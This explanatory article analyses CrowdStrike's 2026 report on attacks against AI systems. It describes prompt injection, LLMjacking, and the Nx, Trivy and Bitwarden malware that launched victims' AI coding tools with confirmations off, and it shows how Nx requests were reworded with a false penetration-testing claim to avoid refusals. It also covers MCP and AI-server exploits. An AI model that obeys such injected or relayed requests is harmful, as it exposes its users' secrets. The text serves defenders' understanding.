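# AI systems as attack targets in CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report

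## What the report is and what it says about attacks on AI

The Global Threat Report is an annual survey of computer attacks by the American security company CrowdStrike. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026), published on 24 February 2026, covers attacks in 2025. Most of its analysis concerns ransomware, Chinese state hacking, break-ins to cloud accounts and other long-standing problems, but the press release leads with artificial intelligence. In it, CrowdStrike (2026) called AI "both the accelerant and the target", a phrase that Dille (2026) repeated in the trade publication MeriTalk. Attackers use AI to work faster, and they have also begun to attack the AI systems that other organisations use: coding assistants, email agents, the servers that run them and the accounts billed for them.

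CrowdStrike offers far less material for its claim about targets than for its claim about speed. The claim about targets has one heading, "Threats to AI systems", and takes up about a page and a half of the 58-page report. Two other relevant cases appear under a different heading.

### Where CrowdStrike's evidence comes from

George Kurtz, Dmitri Alperovitch and Gregg Marston founded CrowdStrike in 2011, and Kurtz still runs it. Its main product is Falcon, security software sold to organisations by subscription. According to CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual filing for American investors, customers install a small program called a sensor on each computer and cloud server, and the sensor streams activity records, known as telemetry, back to CrowdStrike. Telemetry might show that a text editor started a command window, which then contacted an unfamiliar address.

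An intelligence team studies the attacker groups, and a threat-hunting team called OverWatch searches the telemetry for break-ins in progress. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), an August follow-up that covers July 2025 to June 2026, the company reports collecting 7 trillion events a day. Software and analysts narrow these to about 14 million leads a day, which result in about 36,000 warnings to customers over a year.

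CrowdStrike also draws on sources other than telemetry. Its consultants help customers after break-ins and see the damage firsthand. Its analysts read online forums, criminal and otherwise, and counted how often users there mentioned each AI model in 2025. ChatGPT led by a wide margin, which CrowdStrike attributes mainly to its general popularity. The analysts also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems or credentials that record what attackers do with them. CrowdStrike uses these sources to track 281 named groups, 24 of which it named in 2025, and 150 clusters of activity it has not yet named. The second word of a group's name indicates its country or motive: BEAR for Russia, PANDA for China, CHOLLIMA for North Korea, and SPIDER for criminals seeking money.

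CrowdStrike's telemetry is good evidence about machines that run its sensor and weaker evidence about everything else. CrowdStrike may see little of what happens on a laptop without the sensor or in an AI service that runs on a supplier's computers. The telemetry is also private, so outsiders cannot recount the totals.

CrowdStrike also sells defenses against these attacks, and the last nine pages of the Global Threat Report describe the company and its products, including one that monitors AI agents and the prompts people give to AI tools. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, reported in December that a CrowdStrike product for securing AI agents had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year. A commercial interest of that size is a reason to read the report's labels and totals with care. It is a weaker reason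 to doubt that the incidents happened, because several include details that anyone can look up, such as a public vulnerability number or the name of a software package.

### A company with three AI systems

An imaginary company that sells scheduling software uses AI in three ways. Its programmers use an AI command-line tool, a coding assistant that runs in a computer's text terminal and has access to the files on that computer. Its customer-service staff have an AI agent for email. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, and this one reads incoming messages, looks up orders and sends replies. It connects to the mail service through an MCP server, a connector that uses a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, to give an agent access to an outside service or data source. The agent runs on one of the company's own servers, on a ready-made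 platform for building agents. The scheduling product itself sends text to a language model at a cloud provider, which identifies the company by a secret key and bills it for usage.

An organisation's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider could try to enter or misuse its systems. This company's attack surface used to consist of laptops, a website, a mail server and employees who might believe a false phone call. Its AI systems enlarge it. In its summary of the August findings, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that attackers target AI systems to steal secrets, abuse access to models and take computing power. The company's coding assistant can read passwords on the programmers' laptops, its model account gives access to expensive models, and its agent's server has processors that a thief could use to mine cryptocurrency.

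The most conventional attack exploits a flaw in the agent-building platform and doesn't involve the language model. If the flaw allows remote code execution, an outsider can run their own program on the company's server and take anything stored there, including the passwords the agent uses.

An attacker can also reach the company through software or services it already trusts, which is called a supply chain attack. The company's programmers download packages from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software, and those packages pull in others. An attacker who adds malicious code to one popular package can reach every company that installs it. Companies get connectors for AI agents, such as MCP servers, in much the same way, so attackers can distribute counterfeit ones too. If a programmer's laptop already has an AI command-line tool with access to the files, malicious code that reaches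 the laptop can simply send the tool a request.

Prompt injection is the only route that exists solely because of language models. An attacker writes text that gets an AI system to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. This can work because a model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell which words it should obey. For example, a stranger could email the company and hide a line in the message asking its AI agent to send on a customer's details. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is in material the AI reads rather than typed to it directly. CrowdStrike adds that the danger comes from attackers exploiting how AI systems process instructions, not from malice in the AI.

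Jailbreaking is related to prompt injection, but its aim is to make a model produce things that its safeguards would normally block, such as malware. A prompt injection usually harms the system's owner, whereas a jailbreak may harm someone who has never used the model.

The remaining target is the key to the model account. Anyone who copies it can send their own requests to the model while the scheduling company pays. This is called LLMjacking (an LLM is a large language model). It works even if neither the model nor the company's software has a flaw, because the cloud provider accepts requests made with a valid key.

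### Attackers who use AI and attackers who attack it

Much of CrowdStrike's account of AI in 2025 concerns attackers' use of it. The report counts 89% more attacks than in 2024 by what it calls AI-enabled adversaries, a label it does not formally define. PUNK SPIDER, a ransomware gang, used scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. FANCY BEAR, a Russia-linked group, targeted Ukrainian government bodies with malware called LAMEHUG, which got its commands for collecting documents from a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, through the hosting service Hugging Face. CrowdStrike judged LAMEHUG no real advance on conventional malware. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group that gets its people hired under false identities, used AI image tools to invent job applicants and coding assistants to do the work once they were hired. CrowdStrike wrote in February that attackers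 had evidently not adopted at scale attacks that AI agents carry out with little supervision, but that judgement soon became outdated. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, described a CrowdStrike study from October of four attacker groups running such campaigns, two of which broke into "numerous organizations" with quite simple set-ups. By December, Thoelcke reported, Kurtz was saying that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted.

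The distinction between AI as an accelerant and AI as a target needs some care, because similar malware can fall on either side. FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG queried a language model for commands, and so did malware that another attacker planted in August 2025 in npm packages of Nx, a system for building software. LAMEHUG used a model that the attackers had picked on an outside service, so the victims need not have owned any AI. The Nx malware looked for AI command-line tools that the victims had installed on their own machines. A workable test is to count AI as a target if the AI system, component or account that the attacker misused belonged to the victim.

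The test also excludes a group of cases that could otherwise inflate the total. In 2025, criminals exploited the popularity of AI by disguising malware as DeepSeek and other AI programs, and people who wanted those programs installed it. CrowdStrike puts these cases in a separate box and notes that they do not directly target generative AI.

Published counts don't always separate attacks on AI from attacks that use it. In the August follow-up, CrowdStrike sorted its observations by MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used in attacks on or with AI systems. One chart includes both attackers who get a chatbot to write their commands, which CrowdStrike calls the most common way for attackers to adopt AI, and attackers who poison the AI software that other people install. Readers therefore could not tell from a rising count of ATLAS techniques whether AI is being attacked more often.

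### The cases from 2025

Under "Threats to AI systems," CrowdStrike first describes attacks on Langflow, a platform for building AI agents. Starting in April 2025, numerous attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow to steal credentials and install malware, including ransomware. CrowdStrike then describes postmark-mcp, which imitated the MCP server maintained by the email company Postmark and forwarded users' emails to an address the attacker controlled. A diagram presents these as the two types of threat: direct exploitation of flaws in AI platforms and tools, and mimicry of trusted AI components.

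The report covers prompt injection on the next page, outside the diagram. It gives one example, a phishing email in which attackers hid text meant to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious mail. CrowdStrike calls this "one reported case" and adds that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

Two more cases qualify as attacks on AI by the test of whose AI was involved, but the report covers them two pages earlier, in its account of how attackers use AI for technical work. One is the Nx malware. The other began in November 2025, when attackers tampered with 690 npm packages to spread a program that steals credentials. To see what happens to such credentials, CrowdStrike left some in a public code repository as a honeypot. Someone took them and tried to call one of Anthropic's Claude 3 models in seven regions of a cloud provider.

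The Nx case could go under either heading, because the attackers both used AI and misused their victims' AI. CrowdStrike's report uses it to illustrate a change in how attackers behave once they are inside a machine, while the press release makes it the first example under "AI Is the New Attack Surface". The wording also differs. The report says CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code, whereas the release describes attackers "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations". The release makes the stronger claim, because a computer can run the code without having an AI tool that acts on its prompts, and the report's text does not quite support it.

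Nx is also the only one of the five cases for which CrowdStrike gives a number of victims. The report doesn't say how many organisations were affected in the Langflow case or how many people used the counterfeit connector. It gives no date or victim for the phishing email, and the credentials that someone tried on Claude were CrowdStrike's own bait. The cases show that attackers tried each of these routes, but they give very little idea how often.

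### "Not fundamentally novel"

The report's analysis is more measured than its foreword and press release. Kurtz writes in the foreword of "a new dimension of risk", and the press release includes the slogan "Prompts are the New Malware". The analysts write that, for attackers who use it, AI "primarily enhances established tactics" and has not created new kinds of attack. They also call the threats that arise as companies build AI into their business "not fundamentally novel", though they say these threats leave defenders with a broader attack surface that is harder to secure.

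For most of the cases this seems right. Flaws in internet-facing servers, tampered packages, lookalike software and stolen cloud keys were all problems for companies before they used language models. If Langflow had been a platform for building online shops, the same kind of flaw would have done much the same harm. Prompt injection fits the verdict less well. It resembles older attacks in which a program treats data as commands, such as the SQL injection against a database that CrowdStrike records elsewhere in the report. But programmers can keep data and commands apart in a database query, which is much harder to do when both are ordinary sentences.

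CrowdStrike expects the attack surface to include AI models, their training data, AI agents and the software supply chain around them. It also warns that attackers may try to compromise AI agents that a company trusts, "effectively creating malicious insiders". The comparison is fair because an agent can have the same kind of access as an employee. The email agent at the scheduling company has a valid login and good reason to open customers' messages. If an attacker gained control of it, its thefts would look much like its normal work in the records, as a dishonest employee's might. CrowdStrike thinks the problem is worse because organisations see so little of what their AI systems do.

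This forecast is broader than its supporting evidence. No attacker in the five cases tampered with training data or altered a model. The case closest to a malicious insider is postmark-mcp, where an agent could work normally while the connector passed the mail to someone else. The prediction about supply chains had the strongest evidence in 2025, and by August CrowdStrike was describing the AI ecosystem as the next battleground for such attacks.

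Concern about insider threats has since widened to include AI agents that no attacker has tampered with. TECH+'s *AIエージェントは悪意がなくても内部脅威に、どう防ぐ？* (2026), a Japanese interview with CrowdStrike's field technology chief Fabio Fratucello, discusses how a company's own agents could become an insider threat without malicious intent.

The five cases from 2025 match the attack routes as follows.

| Case | CrowdStrike's heading | Attack route |
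|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to Langflow servers | Threats to AI systems | Security flaw in an AI platform |
| postmark-mcp, the imitation email connector | Threats to AI systems | Counterfeit AI component |
| Phishing email with hidden text for an AI mail sorter | Threats to AI systems | Indirect prompt injection |
| Nx packages that used victims' AI command-line tools | AI-enhanced threats | Malware that gives orders to the victim's AI, after a supply chain attack |
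| Honeypot credentials tried on a Claude 3 model | AI-enhanced threats | Stolen keys for an AI service |

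## Malware that gives orders to the victim's own AI tools

The attack on Nx in August 2025 is unusually well documented because the malware uploaded what it stole to public web pages, where security companies could download and count it. Their counts are an outside check on the most prominent number in CrowdStrike's press release about attacks on AI, the "more than 90 organizations". They also help show how much a thief with malicious code on a programmer's laptop gains by giving orders to the AI tool there.

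### How the attacker gained the power to publish Nx

Nx helps programmers build and test large software projects. Its packages are installed about 6 million times a week, according to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), a post-mortem from the company that maintains Nx.

The Nx team keeps its code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Outsiders can propose changes there by opening pull requests, and projects can have workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically when certain events occur. On 21 August the team added a workflow to check the format of pull request titles. The script inserted each title into a command without first making it harmless, so anyone could put their own command in a title and GitHub would run it. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that night. The team removed the workflow from the main version of the code the next afternoon, but it remained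 in older branches, which are parallel copies of the code.

OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces Nx's security advisory with an hour-by-hour timeline. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title. The Nx team believes the pull request targeted one of the outdated branches.

Strumpflohner explains why this was enough to steal Nx's npm publishing token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. The title-checking workflow ran with the project's rights, although an outsider had triggered it. Nx also still had an old GitHub default that let workflows change the project's code. GitHub had introduced a safer default in February 2023, but only for new projects. The workflow that publishes Nx to npm had a manual trigger, which other programs could also use. The attacker's command started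 that workflow with an altered script that sent the token to an outside address. The attacker could then publish new versions of Nx without changing its official code.

The first malicious versions appeared on npm at 6:32 pm Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported them on GitHub at 8:30 pm, and a team member noticed at 9:58 pm. npm removed the packages at 10:44 pm, except for two smaller ones that, according to the advisory, stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. Strumpflohner's figure of four hours' total exposure is therefore right for the main package but not for those two. None of the malicious versions had the signature that ties a package to the project's own build system, which is how the team worked out that they had come from somewhere else. npm installs packages even without this signature.

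Nx has since stopped publishing with this kind of token, and a person must now approve each release. Strumpflohner thinks the critical mistake was letting anyone who got into the project's trusted environment also publish to npm. The break-in exploited a badly written script and overly broad permissions, and did not involve AI.

### What happened on an infected machine

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it, so the victims did not have to use Nx. Some had not chosen to install it, because Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, downloaded the latest copy of Nx to check its version number. For about four hours that evening, opening the editor could infect a machine.

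The script collected GitHub and npm tokens and the machine's environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys. It then looked for three AI command-line tools: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool, requested a list of potentially sensitive files, and used the list to choose more files to steal. It also edited the terminal's start-up files so that opening a new window would prompt for the user's password and then shut down the machine.

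The script used the victim's own GitHub login to create a public repository, or project folder, in the victim's account and upload the stolen data to it. The repositories' names began with "s1ngularity-repository", which gave the attack its common name. The script encoded the data in a way that anyone could reverse. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attacker used GitHub to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. The script could upload only from machines that had GitHub's command-line tool and a working login. Other people may have run the malware without their data reaching GitHub, so the published victim counts are minimums.

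### Why the AI tools obeyed, and what they added

An AI command-line tool runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so it can usually read any file that person can. Its main safeguard is that it asks for confirmation before doing anything risky. All three tools have a setting that turns off these confirmations so programmers can leave them working unattended, and the malware started them with that setting on. The model then received the malware's request in the same way as one typed by the programmer.

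The malware already had those rights, so it could have searched the disk without AI. The first version of its request consisted largely of folders to look in and file names associated with cryptocurrency wallets and keys, which a few lines of conventional code could have matched. Later versions described the kind of file the attacker wanted and left more of the choice to the model. A model can recognise an unusually named password file that a fixed list of names would miss.

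Wiz also thinks AI may help malware avoid detection. Security software that recognises code for searching through wallets has less to detect when the malware instead contains plain English instructions for an AI tool to do the search, and the tool reading the disk is one the programmer installed on purpose. Wiz sees a trade-off with reliability, because the tool must be installed and logged in, and it may refuse the request.

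The attacker seems to have learned this during the evening. Wiz found three versions of the request, all released within about two hours according to the timeline in the advisory. The second told the model that it was doing authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Wiz linked that phrase to refusals by the models. The third version dropped it and presented the job as a plain search for configuration files. All three requested only the locations of files, which a programmer might reasonably want to know, and the malware's ordinary code carried out the theft.

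*The s1ngularity attack* (2025), by Okta, which sells login systems, called the technique a "foreboding escalation in attacker ingenuity" that went beyond simple scripts. Okta also dated the attack to mid-September and blamed phishing, but Nx's own records contradict both claims. The technique was new, as Okta said, but the stolen data offers little evidence that it worked better than a script.

### How often the AI step worked

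The security company Wiz measured the results with data from over a thousand victims. *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025), by GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked passwords, analysed 1,079 of the repositories that the malware created.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct secrets leaked at first | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About 50% | 33% |
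| Result of the AI step | Took data in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted machines wrote the list |
| Private repositories exposed later | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

Both companies report a success rate of roughly a quarter, but they may be measuring different groups. GitGuardian's 95 machines are 26% of those with an AI tool, and only about 9% of all the victims it studied. Wiz doesn't define its "cases". It found stolen files in 250 of them, which would be just under a quarter of all the victims in its sample, with or without an AI tool. If Wiz's figure comes from that calculation, close to half of the machines with a tool yielded some files, nearly twice GitGuardian's rate. Wiz's earlier post, *s1ngularity*, likewise reported that the AI step succeeded "in hundreds of cases". GitGuardian published its figures within two days of the attack, so its sample may have been less complete.

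GitGuardian emphasised that many tools refused, which it called an "unintentional but valuable security control". Wiz reports that attempts also failed because some Claude accounts had run out of credit, some tools had login problems, and Claude's no-questions setting sometimes needed its own approval. It also reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests that reached it, and that Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because by default it works only inside the folder where it was started. Refusals helped, but a company could hardly rely on them when Claude let through about three quarters of requests, especially as the attacker was rewriting the request to avoid being refused.

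Even when a tool followed the malware's instructions, the result was often worthless. In many cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files that belonged to Nx. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct secrets that still worked in its sample of about 20,000 files. Most were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the request mainly targeted wallets.

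That is less than 5% of the more than 2,000 secrets in the whole leak. The malware's ordinary code took most of the rest from places where programmers commonly keep them. Without the AI step, the attacker would have stolen nearly as many.

### What the attackers did with the tokens

GitHub began hiding the repositories early on 27 August, but this did not cancel the tokens inside them, which anyone could already have copied. Wiz tested the GitHub tokens more than 24 hours after the repositories were hidden, and almost 90% still worked.

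On 28 August attackers began using the tokens to log in to victims' accounts and make private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 accounts affected in this way, two thirds of them belonging to organisations. GitGuardian found 82,901 further secrets in the newly exposed code, 11,168 of them valid. GitHub had cancelled most of the stolen tokens by the evening of 30 August, but about 5% still worked. The next evening, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

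One victim also lost control of its cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the case, which was handled by Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which installed malware that stole the employee's GitHub token. Later that day, someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub projects. Two days after the infection, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 began searching those projects for more credentials and found some for an automated account.

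The company had set up its Amazon cloud to trust automated jobs from GitHub, so that programmers could release software without storing a permanent cloud password. UNC6426 used the automated account to get temporary cloud credentials. These allowed the group to create new roles, and it created one with full administrator rights. It went from a stolen token to control of the company's Amazon cloud in under 72 hours. It then copied stored files, shut down live servers and databases, and made all the company's internal code public. The company noticed three days after the infection and removed the intruders.

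In this case too, the malware tried to use an AI tool on the employee's machine. According to a timeline in the Google Cloud report, AI helped identify files of interest, but the main text mentions only an attempt. The AI probably made little difference to the outcome. The intruders got in with a GitHub token, which the malware could extract without AI, and they took over the cloud environment because an automated account had far more permissions than it needed.

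### "More than 90 organizations"

In its report, CrowdStrike used this number for customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx code. The claim that attackers had exploited AI tools at that many organisations appears only in the press release. The release doesn't name Nx, but it has the same number and the same description of AI tools generating commands to steal credentials and cryptocurrency.

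CrowdStrike's report has no figures for how many of these customers had an AI tool on an infected machine, or for how often the tool followed the malware's instructions.

The outside measurements allow a rough estimate, assuming that each of 90 customers had one infected machine. If those machines were typical of GitGuardian's sample, about 30 would have had an AI tool, and on about eight of them the tool would have produced the list of files. On Wiz's figures, about 45 would have had a tool and perhaps 22 would have lost files through it. Some customers must have had several infected machines, which would raise their chances. The true number could therefore be much higher, but the outside data gives no reason to expect that it reached 90.

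The number is much too low, however, as a measure of how far the Nx malware spread. It covers only CrowdStrike's customers, and Wiz found over 1,700 users whose secrets had leaked. Wiz notified more than 50 major organisations, most of which said this was the first they had heard of it.

CrowdStrike's press release describes attempted exploitation as successful, and people who read only the release can't tell. The malware searched for AI tools wherever it ran, so CrowdStrike could accurately have written that attackers *tried* to exploit them at more than 90 organisations. That would still be a striking number for a technique that was new in August 2025.

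### Whether this was prompt injection

The press release and Kurtz's foreword both describe attackers "injecting" malicious prompts. Whether that is the right word depends on how prompt injection is defined. CrowdStrike defines it broadly, as crafting inputs that influence an AI system's behaviour in unintended ways. The Nx malware easily fits that definition, since no programmer intended their coding assistant to list what an attacker could steal.

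But the term usually refers to a model treating material it is working on as its owner's instructions, as the scheduling company's email agent might. With Nx, the malware instead started the AI tool under the programmer's account and gave it a request through the normal channel. Even a model that could perfectly separate its owner's instructions from everything else would have treated this request as its owner's.

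The second version of the request is more like a jailbreak than the other two, which were simply requests, because it included a false claim of permission that might have kept the model from refusing.

Google Cloud's report offers a better comparison, treating the technique as an extension of "living off the land", a long-established practice in which intruders use the administrative programs already on a machine so they can bring in fewer suspicious ones. AI command-line tools suit this practice because they can read files, run commands and work out the details from a short description. Google Cloud therefore recommends that companies monitor AI tools as closely as administrators' command-line tools.

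The choice of term matters because a company that read about prompt injection at 90 organisations might buy a product that screens incoming emails and web pages for hidden instructions. That product would have done nothing against Nx, because the attacker already had code running on the machine. The outcome then depended on which files and passwords the AI tool could reach, and whether a program could turn off the tool's requests for confirmation.

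### Repeats in 2026

The closest repeat came six months later, in a code editor extension for Trivy, a widely used program that checks software for security flaws. Attackers who had stolen a publishing token released two malicious versions of the extension on Open VSX, an extension marketplace. VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates them to 27 and 28 February and reports that the marketplace removed both on the 28th. *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, by the security vendor Grith, attributes the release to an attacker called hackerbot-claw, which it describes as an AI agent.

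When a programmer opened a project, the extension silently started five AI coding tools (Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Kiro) with their permission checks off and gave each the same request. The main difference from the Nx malware, which requested a list and did the rest itself, was that the attacker left more of the theft to the AI tools. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), the Trivy extension's request was designed to make the tools gather sensitive information and publish it through a GitHub repository. Leaving more of the theft to the tools means there is less malicious code for a security program to find, but it gives the model more opportunities to refuse or make a mistake.

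NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists GitHub's severity score of 10 out of 10. The score reflects how much harm the extension could do to someone who installed it. Neither database entry gives a number of victims, so it is unclear whether this approach was more successful than the Nx attacker's.

In April 2026 attackers tampered with the npm version of Bitwarden's command-line tool, which gives programmers access to their stored passwords. GitGuardian (2026) found that the malware looked for six AI coding assistants and sent each a short greeting to see whether it answered. The malware started Claude with confirmation switched off so that the programmer wouldn't notice. This test would rule out tools without credit or a valid login, which had not worked for the Nx attacker.

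The Bitwarden attackers made surprisingly little use of the AI assistants they found. Once an assistant replied, the malware added about 3,500 bytes of anti-AI manifesto to the terminal's start-up files. Security Boulevard's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026) reports that this text ends up in the assistant's input. The malware also stole cloud credentials and the settings of AI tools, but GitGuardian does not say the assistants helped. The case is better evidence that attackers now expect to find AI tools on programmers' machines than that they have found a profitable use for them.

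Endor Labs' *Sandworm Mode* describes malware in npm packages that installs a malicious MCP server in coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, then uses prompt injection to try to trick them. The term "prompt injection" fits here because the attacker's text reaches the model through the server rather than as a request from the user.

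## Security flaws in the servers that build and run AI applications

The Nx and Trivy attackers had to get malicious code onto programmers' machines before they could misuse the AI tools there. A server that builds or runs AI applications can be easier to attack because it often accepts requests from anyone on the internet. If its software has a serious flaw, an attacker may be able to take it over with a single request, without tricking a person or manipulating a language model.

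### Why attackers want these servers

The scheduling company's email agent runs on such a server, on the platform that staff used to build it. The platform has to run code that its users send, which most web servers should never do. Users write small programs to connect a model to a database or tidy up its answers. If the platform doesn't check who sent the code, strangers can run programs on it too.

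The server also holds the email agent's key to the model account and its passwords for the mail service and the order database. AI servers attract attackers because the servers have access to valuable data, are part of the software supply chain and have weak safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026).

Companies have put many AI servers online without basic protection. In May 2026 researchers at Fudan University examined 7,973 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 40.55% had no login, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* (2026). Some of these may offer only public information and have little need for a login, so the figure may overstate how many are open to break-ins. The security company Trend Micro had earlier found 492 MCP servers without client authentication or encryption, as it reported in *Über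 das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors*. Its follow-up, *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*, reported that the number of exposed servers had almost tripled within months.

### Langflow's code check

Langflow users build an agent by dragging boxes onto a screen and connecting them. One box might be a language model and another a store of documents, and the server turns the diagram into a working program. Users can also write their own boxes in Python, and Langflow has a function that checks this code for errors.

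Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai discovered the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, and explained in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (2025) how the check let outsiders take over the server. Anyone who could reach the server could send code to the check without logging in, and the check passed that code to a Python command that runs whatever it receives.

Python runs some parts of a function's definition as soon as the function is defined, for example to work out the default values of its inputs. The main body runs only when another part of the program calls the function, which is why a check that only defines functions might seem safe. An attacker could put code in one of the parts that run immediately, and the server would run it during the check. From there the attacker could reach any data source connected to Langflow.

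GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, classifies this flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, while Sunkavally and CrowdStrike call it code injection. Both are accurate. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login to use the check. People with a login can still run code on the server, since that is much of what Langflow is for.

The flaw became public on 7 April 2025. Sunkavally published the full details two days later because someone else had already released an exploit. A fixed version was available by then. On 5 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue entry, *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*, set a deadline of 26 May for fixing it, seven weeks after it became public. CrowdStrike dates the first attacks to April,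 so attackers had several weeks to use the flaw before organisations bound by the deadline had to fix it.

CrowdStrike reports that, besides stealing credentials, attackers achieved persistence, a way back into the server that survives a restart or repair. The ransomware in these attacks included Cerber, which encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand payment. CISA's entry lists use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown", which means only that CISA had not confirmed any.

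CrowdStrike also says that the Cerber operators distributed "hundreds of ransom notes". This doesn't necessarily mean hundreds of victims, because ransomware often leaves a note in every folder it encrypts, so a single server could account for them all. CrowdStrike's claim that the attackers "abused users' trust in AI development platforms" is misleading too. Trust may explain why companies installed Langflow and put it online, but the attack required only a server that the attacker could reach and that nobody had updated.

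### Another Langflow flaw in 2026

Langflow published an advisory about another flaw, CVE-2026-33017, on 17 March 2026. The flaw also let strangers run code on the server without logging in. The code ran without a sandbox, a restricted area that would have limited the damage.

Honeypots run by the cloud security company Sysdig recorded the first attacks about 20 hours after the advisory. These began with automated scanning, in which a program tries the same attack on many servers to find vulnerable ones. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers were using Python scripts within 21 hours and then began harvesting data. They did this without a published exploit. Sysdig concluded that attackers often use critical flaws in popular open-source tools before exploit code is public, since an advisory may contain enough detail for them to write their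 own.

Sysdig's evidence is much better on speed than on scale. Its honeypots received attacks from six internet addresses over 48 hours. Four of these addresses sent identical code within minutes of each other. Sysdig thinks the four probably belonged to one operator, which would leave as few as three attackers. Honeypots also can't show how many real companies lost data.

CISA listed this flaw on 25 March, eight days after the advisory, whereas it took four weeks to list the 2025 flaw. According to The Hacker News, CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 8 April to install the fix. That deadline was short by the previous year's standards, but it was still three weeks after an attack that began less than a day after the advisory.

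### The gateway that holds everyone's keys

A company that uses several language models can install an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from the company's programs to the right model. Each program then doesn't need its own account with every supplier. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* explains that a gateway also lets the IT department decide who can use which model and how much.

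LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. It stores a company's real keys for model suppliers' services and gives each team a virtual key, which works only through the gateway and can have a spending limit. This is safer than copying the real keys into dozens of programs, but an attacker who breaks into the gateway can find them all in one place.

In August 2026 Microsoft (2026), which sells security software for such servers, described an attack on one LiteLLM gateway in unusual detail. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker probably got in through the exposed gateway, and says the break-in is consistent with a combination of two flaws.

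CVE-2026-42271 was a flaw in LiteLLM's function for testing MCP servers. Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the software that uses them, and their settings include the command that starts them. LiteLLM tested such a server by running the command in the user's request, much as Langflow's code check ran the code it was checking. The test required a login, but the web framework Starlette had a flaw, CVE-2026-48710, in how it validated the part of a web request that names the site the sender wants to reach. On vulnerable gateways, an attacker could use this flaw to bypass the login and then run commands through the test.

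Brandefense, another security company, reports that LiteLLM fixed the flaw in the test function in version 1.83.7 and that CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 8 June. The US government's flaw database scores the two flaws separately, at 8.8 and 6.5 out of 10. Neither score measures how serious the flaws are together, because the 8.8 is for an attacker who already has a login.

The attacker in Microsoft's case first read the gateway's environment variables, the same kind of settings the Nx malware had collected from laptops. The malicious code picked out values whose names suggested keys, tokens or passwords and sent them to an outside server. It could send them in several ways, in case the company's network blocked one. The stolen values could include keys for model suppliers, the gateway's master key and the address and password of its database.

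The attacker then used the database password to copy LiteLLM's records of models and virtual keys. This made cleanup harder because the company would have to replace the virtual keys as well as the suppliers' keys. If it replaced only the suppliers' keys, a thief who could still reach the gateway might keep using the models through it.

The attacker also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency. The code looked for other intruders' mining programs, deleted the scheduled tasks that would restart them, and adjusted the processor to mine faster. To keep access, the attacker added their own login key to a service account, gave malicious programs names that resembled ordinary parts of Linux, and marked files to make them hard to delete.

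Microsoft also describes an attacker who took more interest in AI. This attacker got into a server running RAGFlow, software that lets a language model answer questions from a company's documents. Microsoft isn't sure which flaw let the attacker in. The attacker changed the code that saves language model settings so that whenever someone entered a new model key, the program sent the attacker a copy and otherwise worked as usual. If the company had suspected a theft and replaced its keys without finding this change, the attacker would have received the new ones too. Microsoft saw no mining on this server.

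Microsoft's remaining case involved Kestra, which runs automated sequences of tasks. An attacker probably used a flaw in its login to create a task, then collected secrets from other programs on the same machine and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft calls Kestra an AI workload, but it is a general automation tool, and the attack Microsoft describes did not depend on a language model. A security company's count of attacks on "AI infrastructure" can therefore include attacks on general-purpose software.

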